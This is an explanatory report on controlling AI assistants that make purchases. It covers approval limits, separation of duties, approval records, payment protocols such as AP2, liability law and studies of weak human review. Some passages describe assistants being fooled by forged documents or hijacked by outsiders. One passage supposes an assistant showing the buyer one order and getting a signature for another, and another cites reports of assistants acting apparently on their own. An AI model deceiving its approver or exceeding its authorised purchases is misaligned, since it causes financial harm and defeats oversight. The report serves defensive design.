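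The finance manager can look for order splitting by listing orders between $180 and $200. A cluster there doesn't by itself prove splitting, since many shops price goods at $199. Carril faced a similar problem with US contracts, which cluster at round numbers regardless of the rules.

A limit can change what people buy even when they don't split purchases. Carril examined federal contracts from 2006 to 2016, when agencies could use simplified procedures up to a threshold that rose from $100,000 to $150,000 in 2011. Contracts piled up just under $100,000 before the change and just under $150,000 after it. Splitting would have caused a pile-up mostly among offices that bought from the same firm or bought the same product more than once in the year, but the pile-up was almost the same among offices that bought from a firm or bought a product only once. Carril concludes that some buyers shrank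 their purchases to fit under the threshold and others gave up on a purchase.

At the firm, an employee might choose a $195 chair over a better one at $230 to avoid asking for approval. The office manager can make this less likely by answering requests quickly and not treating them as a sign of extravagance.

### Field evidence on oversight and discretion

The threshold comparison assumes that an approver does no harm beyond taking up time. Studies have tested the effects of giving government officials more freedom over purchasing, and the results differ by country.

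*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports a field experiment with 600 procurement officers in 26 districts of Punjab, Pakistan, run with the provincial government. The experiment tested financial incentives and a shift of authority from the officials who monitored purchases to the officers who made them. Greater autonomy alone cut the prices officers paid by 9 per cent without reducing quality. The effect was stronger where monitors tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year.

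VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the experiment, recommends fewer checks before purchases and rigorous audits afterwards. It also warns that greater autonomy might attract dishonest officers to the job, which the experiment couldn't test because it studied people already in their posts.

*The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2018) compares Italian public works contracts on either side of a value threshold. Buyers nearly always had to hold an open auction above the threshold, but could more easily choose which firms to invite below it. The study finds that this discretion made the same firm more likely to win repeatedly, but didn't worsen the observed results and may have improved them.

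In their VoxEU account of the research, the three economists report that contractors who had won before and were chosen again finished their current work faster, even though repeated wins might be a sign of favouritism. This gives some support for treating known suppliers more leniently, as the firm's matrix does. The economists warn that the findings may not apply to countries with lighter regulation than Italy.

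This kind of comparison works only if buyers can't choose which side of the threshold a project falls on. The three economists left out road works because those contracts bunched around the threshold. *Procurement with Manipulation*, a later study of Italian public works by Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues, found substantial manipulation just below such thresholds. It occurred in administrations led by appointed officials but not in those led by elected ones.

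Carril's American results also support discretion. Once contracts between $100,000 and $150,000 became eligible for simplified procedures, their cost overruns fell by about $2,800 on average, or 32 per cent, and their delays by 5.7 days, or 7 per cent. The higher threshold also led to about 4,100 more contracts a year and more than $500 million in extra annual spending. It is harder to say whether that money was well spent, because the quality measures mostly track how smoothly a contract ran. For 390 computing projects, though, these measures were consistent with officials' ratings of the results.

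To find the best threshold, Carril built a model in which some officials serve the government's interests and others overpay through corruption or inefficiency. Carril estimates that the first group handles over 82 per cent of purchases and that the full rules cost the two parties an average of $12,800 per contract. The rules therefore mostly burden people who don't need them, and the best threshold in the model is $345,000.

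The results were much worse in Hungary. In 2011 it let public buyers avoid open auctions for contracts worth less than 25 million forints, about $90,000, as long as they invited at least three firms. Szucs (2017), in *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement*, analysed about 51,000 contracts from before and after the reform. Discretion raised prices by 6 to 8 per cent and led buyers to choose contractors that were 10 to 12 per cent less productive. Szucs estimated that the best threshold was about 6 million forints, roughly a quarter of the actual one.

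The Hungarian price estimate needs some caution because it compares the winning bid with the buyer's own earlier estimate of the contract's value, which some buyers had evidently lowered to get under the threshold. Szucs uses a statistical model to correct for how buyers sorted themselves around the threshold, so the result depends partly on the model. The finding about less productive contractors doesn't depend on the buyers' price estimates. The published version, *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2024), reaches the same overall conclusion and finds that discretion benefited firms connected to the governing party.

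Carril's model suggests why the countries differ. Discretion works well when the people who receive it mostly want what their employer wants. It works badly when many of them have friends to reward. A firm's owner should therefore give a higher limit to an office manager with a good record than to one whose brother owns a furniture shop the firm might buy from. With an AI assistant, the main concerns are how often it makes mistakes and how easily outsiders can mislead it.

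These studies also concern much heavier controls than the firm's. Above the American threshold, an official has to write an evaluation plan, have a team score the proposals, and negotiate with the leading bidders, any of whom may formally protest the decision. The estimated cost of $12,800 is more than 8 per cent of a $150,000 contract, while asking a question costs the firm $2, or 1 per cent of a $200 purchase. The American and Pakistani results are therefore a good reason to replace an approver who takes three weeks to answer, but not to abolish a two-minute check.

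Official American guidance leans towards checking before the money leaves. In *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, tells managers to prioritize preventive controls. The standards also add requirements on fraud and improper payments, and GAO says they took effect with the 2026 fiscal year. VoxDev's preference for later audits seems to conflict with this, but a firm can follow both. It should check before making a bank transfer it may never recover, and rely on a later check for a box of pens it can return.

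### Who requests, approves, pays and reconciles

A spending limit doesn't help much if the person who approves a purchase also controls every other step. That person could invent a supplier, approve its invoice, pay it and file the bank statement before anyone else saw it. *Separation of duties* is the rule that no single person or system may request, approve, pay and check the same transaction. GAO calls this "segregation of duties" and includes it among the controls that federal managers should design.

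The last of the four jobs, usually called *reconciling*, is comparing what the firm paid with what it ordered and received. Somebody who reconciles their own payments can hide a mistake or a theft, so someone else needs to do it. The firm could arrange the work as follows.

| Purchase | Requests | Approves | Pays | Reconciles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $200 | Any employee | Owner, through the standing permission | AI assistant | Finance manager |
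| Approved by the office manager | Any other employee | Office manager | AI assistant | Finance manager |
| Approved by the finance manager | Any other employee | Finance manager | Office manager | Owner |
| $10,000 or more | The employee who needs it | Finance manager and owner | Office manager | Outside accountant |

In the first two rows, the assistant may both choose the item and pay for it, because people still approve and check the purchase. This keeps what Fama and Jensen call decision management separate from decision control. For larger purchases, a person releases the payment and can notice if the account number is wrong.

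If an approver wants to buy something, their deputy should approve it. When the office manager needs a new desk, for example, the finance manager approves the request and the owner reconciles the purchase. A finance manager who approves purchases while the office manager is on holiday also shouldn't reconcile them.

Having a second person release the payments for the 100 largest purchases would cost about $200 a year, if each took two minutes. It would pay for itself if it prevented losses of 0.03 per cent of the $658,000 involved. Delays when somebody is away are a bigger drawback, which is another reason to name deputies.

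A very small firm can't give each of the four roles to a different person. If it has only an owner and one employee, the employee can request purchases and prepare payments, while the owner approves them and releases the money. An outside bookkeeper can then reconcile the account each month. The owner should read statements that come directly from the bank, because an employee could alter them before passing them on.

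An owner who works alone has less reason to worry about theft because they have no employees who could steal, but they and their AI assistant can still make mistakes. The owner can let the assistant prepare payments but not release them, and can review large ones again the next morning before releasing them. An accountant who checks the books once a quarter will find some errors late, but often still in time to cancel a subscription or claim a refund.

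### Two copies of one AI model

Filling the empty roles with copies of the same AI model provides a weak check, even though it costs almost nothing and works at any hour, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. If the copy that chooses a purchase misreads a clause about automatic renewal, the copy that approves it may well misread it too, and a forged document that fools one will probably fool the other. The AI approver in Project Vend had this weakness.

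Suppose three quarters of the assistant's mistakes come from blind spots that both copies share, and the second copy catches 80 per cent of the rest. It then catches 20 per cent of all mistakes (0.25 × 0.8). If it reviewed all 3,000 purchases at one cent each, the firm would pay $30 a year and avoid $4,800 in losses, so it is well worth having as an extra check. But if the owner used it to replace the people who review purchases of $200 or more, the yearly cost would rise from $15,120 to $19,230.

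A second system is more useful when it differs from the first. It might be a model from another company, although models trained on similar material may still share some weaknesses. It should read the original order and invoice, because the first assistant's summary may already contain the mistake. The two systems also need separate logins, or someone who takes control of one system can use it to approve that system's own requests.

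Ordinary software is a better check than another AI model for anything a fixed rule can settle. A program that compares an invoice's account number with the one on file will reject a mismatch, however persuasive the accompanying email is. It can't determine whether the firm needs another printer, so a person should still decide that.

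## Recording an approval, making the payment and correcting a wrong one

Approval protects the firm only if the firm pays for the same order the approver saw. Between approval and payment, the price may rise, the supplier may run short, or someone may ask for a different delivery address. The firm's software therefore has to record each approved order and compare it with the current order just before paying.

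The same record matters if the payment turns out to be wrong. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports from a payments conference in November that a bank may see what an assistant spent but not what the customer authorised. Without a record, the customer will find it hard to show the bank, the seller or the assistant's provider what went wrong.

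### What an approval request should show

Suppose the design team asks for ten chairs. The assistant could send the office manager this request on Monday morning:

| Detail | What the office manager sees |
|---|---|
| Payee | Hartley Office Furniture, an approved supplier |
| Items | 10 desk chairs at $150 each |
| Total | $1,560, including $60 for delivery, with nothing more to pay later |
| Account | Bank transfer to the supplier's account on file, unchanged since 2024 |
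| Delivery | The firm's office, by Friday |
| Answer needed by | Wednesday at 10 a.m., when the quote expires |
| Can the firm undo it? | Yes, within 30 days, for an $80 collection fee |
| Reason | The design team has ten new desks and no chairs. Two other suppliers quoted $1,690 and $1,720. |

The account needs its own line because a familiar name offers little protection. An American bank that receives a business transfer can generally rely on the account number, even if the name on the payment belongs to someone else, as long as it doesn't know that the two don't match. The line on undoing the order should say whether that is possible and how much it would cost, since a return could cost $80 or half the price.

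The assistant writes the reason, so that line is the most likely to contain a mistake or overstate the case for approval. It should come last, after the facts. Ordinary software should fill in the other lines directly from the supplier's quote and the firm's records, so that the manager doesn't have to rely on the assistant's summary.

A law firm's alert on Mondaq, a website that republishes legal commentary, says that companies offering AI payments need to be able to show what the user reviewed and authorised, when, and under what conditions, and that a voice prompt or a ticked box is not enough of a record. A firm whose managers approve requests from an AI assistant should likewise save each request as the manager saw it, along with the answer, the time and the login used.

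### When the order changes after the yes

The office manager approves the ten chairs at 10 a.m. on Monday. The supplier then tells the assistant that it sells this chair only in packs of four. That afternoon, an email in the design lead's name asks for delivery to 14 Mill Lane, where the team is supposedly working this week.

| | What the manager approved | The order at checkout |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 10 | 12 |
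| Total | $1,560 | $1,860 |
| Delivery address | The firm's office | 14 Mill Lane |

The new total is still under $2,000, so an assistant that looked only at the spending limits might go ahead. But the limits only determine who can approve an order, and the office manager hasn't approved this one. The manager may not want to spend another $300 on two spare chairs. The new address is more worrying, even though it doesn't affect the price, because a thief could have supplied it to get $1,860 worth of furniture at the firm's expense.

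The assistant should cancel the first approval and contact the design lead through the staff directory to check the address. It should then send a new request with the changes at the top: "This order is for 12 chairs instead of 10, delivered to 14 Mill Lane instead of the office." If it left the old approval in place, it could later use both by mistake and buy 22 chairs. If the supplier sold the chairs only in packs of eight, the order would be 16 chairs for $2,460, and the request would have to go to the finance manager.

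An approval should lapse if the seller, account, items, quantity, delivery address or return terms change, or if the total goes up. A lower total for the same order doesn't need new approval. When the final price is uncertain, perhaps because of shipping, the assistant can ask for approval of "up to $1,620", so that the approver decides how much variation is acceptable.

Each approval should also work only once and expire after two working days, as suggested in the firm's list of approvers. Immediately before paying, the software should check that the approval is still valid and unused, and that it matches the order. It should mark the approval as used at the moment it sends the payment.

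Sometimes a payment service doesn't respond, leaving it unclear whether the payment went through. If the assistant tries again, the firm may pay twice. Many payment services let the customer attach a unique reference to each payment and will process only one payment with that reference, so the assistant can safely try again using the same one. The software should store the receipt next to the approval so the finance manager can compare the two when reconciling.

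### Signed permission in Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) enforces much of this with digital signatures. More than 60 companies, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, supported its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, but that support doesn't mean the protocol is widely used in shops.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has a Checkout Mandate, which proves to the shop that the assistant can place a particular order, and a Payment Mandate, which proves to the payment companies that it can pay for it. A *closed* mandate covers one finished order, while an *open* mandate sets conditions for an order the assistant has yet to put together. The Intent Mandate and Cart Mandate belong to an earlier version of the protocol.

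When the buyer is present, a purchase goes like this:

1. The shop sends the assistant a signed checkout with the details of the order.
2. The assistant prepares the two mandates and ties them to the checkout with a *hash*, a short code calculated from the checkout's contents. Any change to the checkout produces a different code.
3. The buyer sees the order on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary software and not on an AI model, and signs both mandates.
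4. The assistant sends the Payment Mandate to the company that holds the buyer's payment details. That company checks it and releases a credential for the payment.
5. The assistant passes the credential and the Checkout Mandate to the shop, which checks the code against its own checkout and starts the payment.
6. The shop and the payment processor return signed receipts.

The protocol uses a trusted surface because it treats the assistant as a potential attacker. If the assistant controlled the screen, it could show the buyer ten chairs and have them sign for twelve. The hash protects against changes after the signature, since an order for twelve chairs would need a new checkout and the old mandates wouldn't match it. The hash can't stop someone from phoning the supplier after the sale and redirecting the delivery.

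A buyer who will be absent at the time of purchase signs open mandates in advance. Worldline's *Agent Payments Protocol AP2*, which uses the earlier names, gives the example of a shopper who wants a pair of limited-edition trainers from a particular shop as soon as they go on sale, if they cost less than €250. The assistant finds the trainers, signs the closed mandates with its own key, and presents them with the shopper's open ones. The shop and the payment companies then check the order against the shopper's conditions.

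An open mandate is therefore a standing permission, and the signature on the closed mandate shows whether the buyer or the assistant approved the final order. The conditions protect the buyer only from mistakes they cover. If the buyer forgot to specify a size, the assistant could buy the wrong one for €240 and the order would still pass every check.

AP2 limits the damage from a stolen or misused open mandate by tying it to one assistant's key. It also recommends the shortest expiry that leaves enough time for the job. An assistant mustn't present an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. This rule is meant to stop one permission from being used to pay for several orders, but it relies on the assistant to obey it, even though AP2 otherwise treats the assistant as untrusted. A firm should ask its payment provider whether the provider's own software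 also blocks a second use.

Together, the mandates and receipts are evidence of what the buyer and each company saw. Version 0.2 doesn't cover one assistant passing a mandate to another. It also doesn't cover how long anyone must keep these records, how to retrieve them or how to use them to resolve a dispute, so the firm should save its own copies on the day of the purchase.

### The Visa and Mastercard schemes

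Card networks have to tell legitimate assistants from unknown bots and check that a purchase matches what the cardholder wanted. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, an assistant signs its messages to a shop, and the shop can check the signature to see whether Visa recognises the assistant. The signature doesn't show that the cardholder agreed to a particular purchase, so Visa's wider set of tools, Visa Intelligent Commerce, also records the cardholder's instructions and compares the payment with them.

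According to the alert on Mondaq, Visa's rules also require the companies that provide the assistants to register with Visa, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that reflect it, and keep records of each transaction. The alert adds that a provider that follows the rules will probably avoid fines from the network, but its customers can still sue it.

Mastercard's Agent Pay gives a registered assistant a token, a substitute for the card number that works only for that assistant and within the permissions the cardholder has set. Mastercard and Google have also developed Verifiable Intent, a specification that links the cardholder's identity, their instructions and the resulting purchase in one tamper-resistant record.

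A token is much safer for the firm than a card number typed into the assistant's instructions. A dishonest shop that copies the token can't use it elsewhere, and the owner can cancel the token without replacing everyone's cards.

### When a mistaken payment counts as authorised in the United States

If a thief uses somebody's card, American law usually puts most of the loss on the bank. Customers are in a weaker position when their own assistant pays too much or buys the wrong thing, because they gave it access. How much weaker their position is depends on the kind of payment.

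**Consumer bank transfers.** Suppose Dana gives her assistant her bank login and tells it to pay a plumber $400, and it sends $4,000. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, including debit card payments, doesn't count a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it the means of access, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The official commentary applies this to a relative or colleague who exceeds their authority. Dana's bank would very likely treat the $4,000 as authorised, so she would have to ask the plumber for the extra $3,600, which the plumber generally has no right to keep.

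The commentary assumes a human helper, and it is unclear whether the law would treat the assistant as a third party, part of the company that runs it, or Dana's own tool. She would probably lose in any of these cases. Her case would be stronger if the assistant had held only a token limited to $400, because she would never have given it the means to send $4,000.

**Consumer credit cards.** Regulation Z caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. A payment is authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. According to the alert on Mondaq, this arguably covers an assistant that has exceeded its instructions. A cardholder can still dispute a charge for goods they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. If Dana's assistant buys a $900 coffee machine instead of the $90 kettle she wanted, she has a better chance of getting the money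 back by refusing the delivery or leaving the box unopened.

She may still fail, because the seller delivered what the assistant ordered. The alert warns that customers who simply regret a purchase will have a reason to describe it as a delivery problem, and that the seller usually bears the loss if they succeed. Sellers will probably fight such claims and rely on any record that the customer approved the order.

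**Business transfers.** Regulation E doesn't protect the firm's business account, and most of Regulation Z doesn't apply to its business cards. Its bank transfers come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly identical form. A bank and a business customer can agree on a security procedure, such as a login and a one-time code. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally bears the loss from a payment nobody authorised.

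Suppose the assistant uses Monday's approval to transfer $1,860 for the twelve chairs. If it has the firm's login and can read the codes, the bank will have followed the procedure. The firm then can't recover the money by showing that the office manager approved only $1,560, because the bank never saw the firm's approvals page.

The firm can strengthen its claim against the bank over a wrong payment by making an approver part of the bank's procedure. Many banks offer *dual control*, which requires a second person to release each payment through their own login. In *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), a company had turned down dual control and then lost $440,000 when criminals got into its account. A federal appeals court held that the bank's procedure was commercially reasonable and the company had to bear the loss. If the firm's bank agrees to dual control and then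 pays without the second approval, the firm has a much stronger claim.

| Payment | Is it authorised if the assistant exceeded its instructions? | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer bank transfer or debit card | Very likely, if the customer gave the assistant access and hadn't told the bank to stop | Ask the recipient to return the money |
| Consumer credit card | Probably, if the assistant had apparent authority | Dispute goods not accepted or not delivered as agreed |
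| Business bank transfer | The firm is usually bound if the bank followed the agreed procedure | Ask the bank to recall the payment, and the recipient to return it |

The alert describes the allocation of losses between customers and banks as largely settled, but *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* (Hill, 2026) reports that financial services lawyers expect AI assistants to test the limits of consumer protection law and perhaps lead to litigation. The alert seems right about an assistant that misreads its owner's instructions, since the rules already cover human helpers who do the same. Those rules are harder to apply when an outsider has tricked the assistant or taken control of it.

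### How European law differs

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and the British regulations based on it, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the agreed form. A bank's record that somebody used the customer's card or app isn't necessarily enough to prove consent. If a payment was unauthorised, the bank normally has to refund it by the end of the next business day. The customer can usually lose no more than €50 in the EU or £35 in the UK, unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

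A European customer may therefore have a better argument than an American one when an assistant exceeds its instructions. But the bank could answer that the customer consented by giving the assistant their login, or that sharing the login was grossly negligent. It is unclear how courts would decide.

European rules also tie the authentication code for most online payments to a specific amount and payee, and changing either invalidates the code. This would stop an assistant from using a code for $1,560 to pay $1,860, but it wouldn't detect a new delivery address.

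Since 2024, British banks have had to refund up to £85,000 to most consumers and very small businesses who are tricked into making a domestic bank transfer. This helps someone who pays a fake supplier, but not someone whose assistant makes a mistake when no fraud is involved.

### Claims against the assistant's provider

If the bank won't refund the payment, the customer may have a claim against the company that provides the assistant. According to the alert on Mondaq, existing payment law doesn't settle these disputes. The outcome depends on general legal principles and on what the user said, how the assistant interpreted it, and what records exist.

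In the alert's example, an assistant books a flight that meets all the user's instructions but leaves only an hour between connections for the passenger to clear customs and recheck their bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an obvious condition, and the provider could reply that the user never mentioned it. The provider's terms of service may also limit what it owes, so a customer should read them before letting an assistant spend large amounts.

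A confirmation can weaken the user's claim against the provider. The provider has a good defence if the assistant showed the one-hour connection and the user said yes, but the user has a better case if it showed only the airline and the price. A complete approval request is still worth having, because it gives the user a chance to refuse the flight.

### American Express's cover for AI errors

In April 2026, American Express announced Agent Purchase Protection, under which it will protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by an AI assistant's error. The assistant must be registered with American Express and must have sent the company the customer's authenticated instructions. American Express said the protection would come "in the future".

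*American Express's ACE Developer Kit* (Musat, 2026) adds that the company will protect merchants from *chargebacks* when the assistant was at fault. A chargeback is a card payment that a bank takes back from the seller after a dispute. If somebody has compromised the assistant, American Express will treat the payment as fraud.

The company published the technical part, called Intent Intelligence, on 13 October. The customer approves an instruction with details such as the shop and the maximum price, and the assistant receives a token instead of the card number. American Express can then compare the purchase with the instruction before the payment goes through. etailment's *American Express* (2026) reports that an instruction can also include an expiry date or depend on another purchase, such as an instruction to buy travel insurance only after booking the flights.

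The system described in Infobae's *Crean un sistema para frenar compras no autorizadas por humanos* (2026) would block the payment if, for example, a customer asked for white Nike shoes in size 9 and the assistant mistakenly sent the order to Adidas. The company told TechCrunch that it hadn't yet seen a rise in disputes over AI purchases, but it expects one and is preparing for it.

The promise has large gaps. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that customers must first try to return the item where possible, and that claims may fail if the instruction was subjective, such as a request for the "best" or a "really nice" product. American Express hasn't published the full terms, and Intent Intelligence had no live integrations in October. For now, cardholders shouldn't take risks with an assistant that they wouldn't take without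 this cover. Because subjective requests may not be covered, it is also better to write "a grey chair with arms, under $200" than "a nice chair".

### What the banks did in October and November 2026

Several American banks had restricted outside AI assistants within weeks of the release of Meta's assistant, Muse. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, published by Axios on 22 October, that major banks were detecting unauthorised assistants inside customer accounts, and that some assistants had attempted actions that seemed independent of their users' instructions. Customers had generally shared their own logins, which most banks forbid. Many banks couldn't tell whether the customer had directed an assistant's actions.

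Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* says that Reuters confirmed the blocks the same day, but that neither report confirmed that any customer had lost money. Morgan Stanley said it hadn't seen any rogue assistants on its platforms. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that White House AI adviser David Sacks argued that most of the activity came from customers who had chosen to share their logins, and that it was not a cyberattack. The evidence that customers were breaking the banks' rules is therefore much stronger than the evidence that assistants were acting on their own.

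National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* and The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* describe the restrictions.

| Bank | What it did |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Barred outside assistants from acting in accounts. Terms effective 1 January 2027 treat whatever a customer's assistant does as authorised. |
| Citigroup | Barred assistants from logging in or making transactions |
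| Bank of America | Limited access to deposits while it works out who is liable, and wants a person to approve money leaving an account |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks assistants that try to move client money, 10 to 20 times a week |
| Wells Fargo | Allows assistants at the customer's own risk, under terms effective 24 November |

Most of these banks still let customers share information such as balances through approved services that can't move money. The banks also have a commercial reason to keep assistants out, because an assistant could move a customer's idle cash from a checking account paying 0.1 per cent to one paying over 3 per cent. The Paypers cites an estimate that paying 3 per cent on such balances would cost JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year. This gives the banks less reason to hurry to find a safe way of letting assistants in, though the security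 concerns may still be valid.

Wells Fargo has the most demanding terms for revoking an assistant's authority. According to Realtid's *Bankerna*, customers must revoke it in time, keep proof that they have done so, and show the bank that proof on request. They remain responsible until they have told the bank. A bank spokesperson said this was because customers can give and withdraw authority outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't see the change. Elaine Duffus, a consultant, asked what would happen if a customer did all this and the assistant kept acting anyway.

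Regulation E suggests that once a consumer has told the bank that the assistant's transfers are no longer authorised, later ones shouldn't count as authorised merely because the consumer once shared the login. Federal law also prevents banks from using a contract to take away a consumer's rights under the rule. Citi's new terms, which Realtid says hold customers responsible even if a hacker gets their login from the assistant, may conflict with this. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) notes that the banks' warnings don't automatically override consumer law. A business account has less protection, so the firm should assume its bank's terms will apply as written.

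If the firm's bank bars outside assistants, the assistant can pay by card or prepare a transfer for a person to release. If the bank allows them, the owner could give the assistant a separate account with only enough money for a week's small purchases. Robinhood, an American brokerage, offers something similar, with separate funds, limits and a kill switch. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* notes that Robinhood's customers still bear the risk.

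### The first hours after a wrong payment

A bank transfer can be almost impossible to recover once the recipient has moved the money, so the firm shouldn't spend the morning working out why the assistant made the mistake. The finance manager, or the deputy if the finance manager is away, should do the following:

1. Stop the assistant from paying anyone else. Freeze its card, cancel its tokens, and change any password it has. Deleting the app may leave its access in place.
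2. Phone the bank on a number already on file and ask it to cancel or recall the payment. Write down the time and the reference number.
3. Tell the bank in writing that the assistant no longer has authority to act for the firm, and keep a copy.
4. Ask the seller to cancel the order. If the goods arrive anyway, leave them unused.
5. Save the original instruction, the approval request, the answer, any mandates and receipts, and the assistant's activity log. Ask the provider to keep its own records too.
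6. If an outsider deceived the assistant or broke into an account, report the fraud to the bank and to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which can sometimes help banks freeze the money.

For the twelve chairs, the fourth step should come first, because they may already be on a van to Mill Lane and a quick call could stop the delivery. The $1,860 went to the right supplier. If it had gone to a false account, the call to the bank would be more urgent.

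The firm should describe the mistake to the bank accurately. If it gave its assistant the login but tells the bank that a thief made the payment, it could lose the bank's trust and delay a recall that might otherwise have worked.

By law, consumers generally have 60 days from the first statement that shows an error to report it to their bank or, in writing, to their credit card company. If somebody has stolen their debit card or login, reporting it within two business days of finding out usually limits their loss to $50. A business may have much less time under its account agreement, so the finance manager should look up the deadline before the assistant makes its first payment.

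## Keeping human review from becoming a formality

The firm's $200 limit rests on the assumption that its approvers catch half of the assistant's mistakes. Nobody has checked that assumption, and an office manager who has approved two hundred sensible orders in a row has little reason to read the next one closely.

A shorter queue should relieve approval fatigue, which comes from the number of requests. *Automation bias*, which is undue trust in a machine's proposal, can affect even an approver who sees only one request a week. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how this bias has led people in settings such as aviation to overlook problems that a system failed to flag and to follow wrong advice from the system. At the firm, the office manager might miss an automatic renewal because the assistant didn't mention it, or accept an unsuitable supplier because the assistant recommended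 it.

The report also cites an experiment with 2,784 people who reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. The firm's approvals page should therefore make refusing an order as easy as accepting it, because tired people are likely to accept if that takes one click while refusing requires a written explanation.

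### What an approval log can show

An approver's acceptance rate is a poor measure of how carefully they read requests. If the assistant gets 2 per cent of purchases wrong, an approver who catches every mistake accepts 98 per cent of requests, one who catches half accepts 99 per cent, and one who catches a tenth accepts 99.8 per cent. Over the firm's 600 requests a year, they would refuse twelve, six and about one respectively. Review can therefore get much worse before anyone notices, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also warns.

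Comparing entries within the log is more useful. For each request, the software should record when the approver opened it, whether they looked at the supplier's quote, what they answered and when.

| Comparison | Sign of approval fatigue | Sign of automation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Early and late requests on a busy day | Reading time and refusals fall as the day goes on | Both are low from the first request |
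| Requests from the assistant and from employees | The approver rushes both when the queue is long | The approver reads the assistant's requests less closely |
| Opening the supplier's quote | The approver stops doing it late in the day | The approver rarely does it when the assistant has written a summary |

The firm gets only two or three requests on an average working day, so automation bias is probably its bigger danger. A company whose approvers answer fifty requests in a morning has to worry about both dangers.

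An approver's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have missed an error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an AI assistant that sometimes left a defect in the code. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 defects that the provided checks didn't reveal. When they missed one, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of cases.

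Time was a better clue, as participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on the repair, so the gap overstates the difference in time spent checking. Reading time would be a poor target, because an approver who has to spend a minute on each request can leave it open without reading it.

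Skill mattered too. The six beginners resolved 17 per cent of the hidden defects, and the seven advanced programmers resolved 57 per cent. The groups were small, but the result supports dividing requests by subject, as the firm's authority matrix does.

### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports how people respond to permission requests from Claude Code, the company's coding assistant. Users accepted 97 per cent of requests to take a single action but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the assistant showed them.

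These figures measure different things. Most single actions were probably safe, and someone can reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach. Still, the gap suggests that people engage more when asked about something they have an opinion on.

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it knew the right answer. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command.

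| Reviewer | Share of dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| All testers | 13.6% |
| Testers early in a session | About 17% |
| Testers after 50 or more requests | About 5% |
| Automatic check | 89% |

The automatic check reviews an assistant's actions, lets the ones it considers safe go ahead and blocks the ones it considers risky.

The fall from 17 to 5 per cent looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main reason for the low overall figure, because testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. A firm that only cut the number of requests might still have approvers who miss most mistakes. The testers also added little to the automatic check, which would have stopped 937 commands on its own and 943 when combined with the testers.

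The 13.6 per cent catch rate may not be typical of human review. Anthropic sells the product and used the results to justify a new default setting. The testers had nothing at stake, since they weren't working on their own projects and approving the command did no damage. The task was coding, and a line of code can be harder to judge than an order for twelve chairs. Anthropic still advises people to review the assistant's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

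The company said in October that it would make the automatic check the default in most Claude apps for individuals and teams. An owner who uses one of these apps shouldn't assume it will ask before every action, and should find out which actions still need a person's approval.

### What a low catch rate would mean for the firm

Suppose the firm's approvers did no better than the testers. With a 2 per cent error rate and a cost of $2 a question, asking would break even at a possible loss of

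$2 ÷ (0.02 × 0.136) ≈ $735

The figure is $100 for an approver who catches every mistake, but it would be $2,000 at the 5 per cent catch rate testers had after 50 requests.

Reviewing the 500 purchases between $200 and $2,000, which average $700 each, would cost $1,000 a year and save about $950, so it would no longer quite pay for itself. Reviewing the 100 larger purchases would still be well worth it, since it would cost $200 and save about $1,790.

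Applying the testers' rate to purchases is only an illustration. The office manager may do better than the testers, because the manager knows what the firm needs, has to live with the result, and never sees fifty requests in a row. But a wrong digit in an account number is much harder to notice than a clearly dangerous command. The firm therefore has to measure its own rate.

### How experienced users supervise an assistant

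Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how people's habits change as they gain experience with Claude Code. Newer users let it work without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the assistant more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the assistant finishes or asks something, or when the user stops it.

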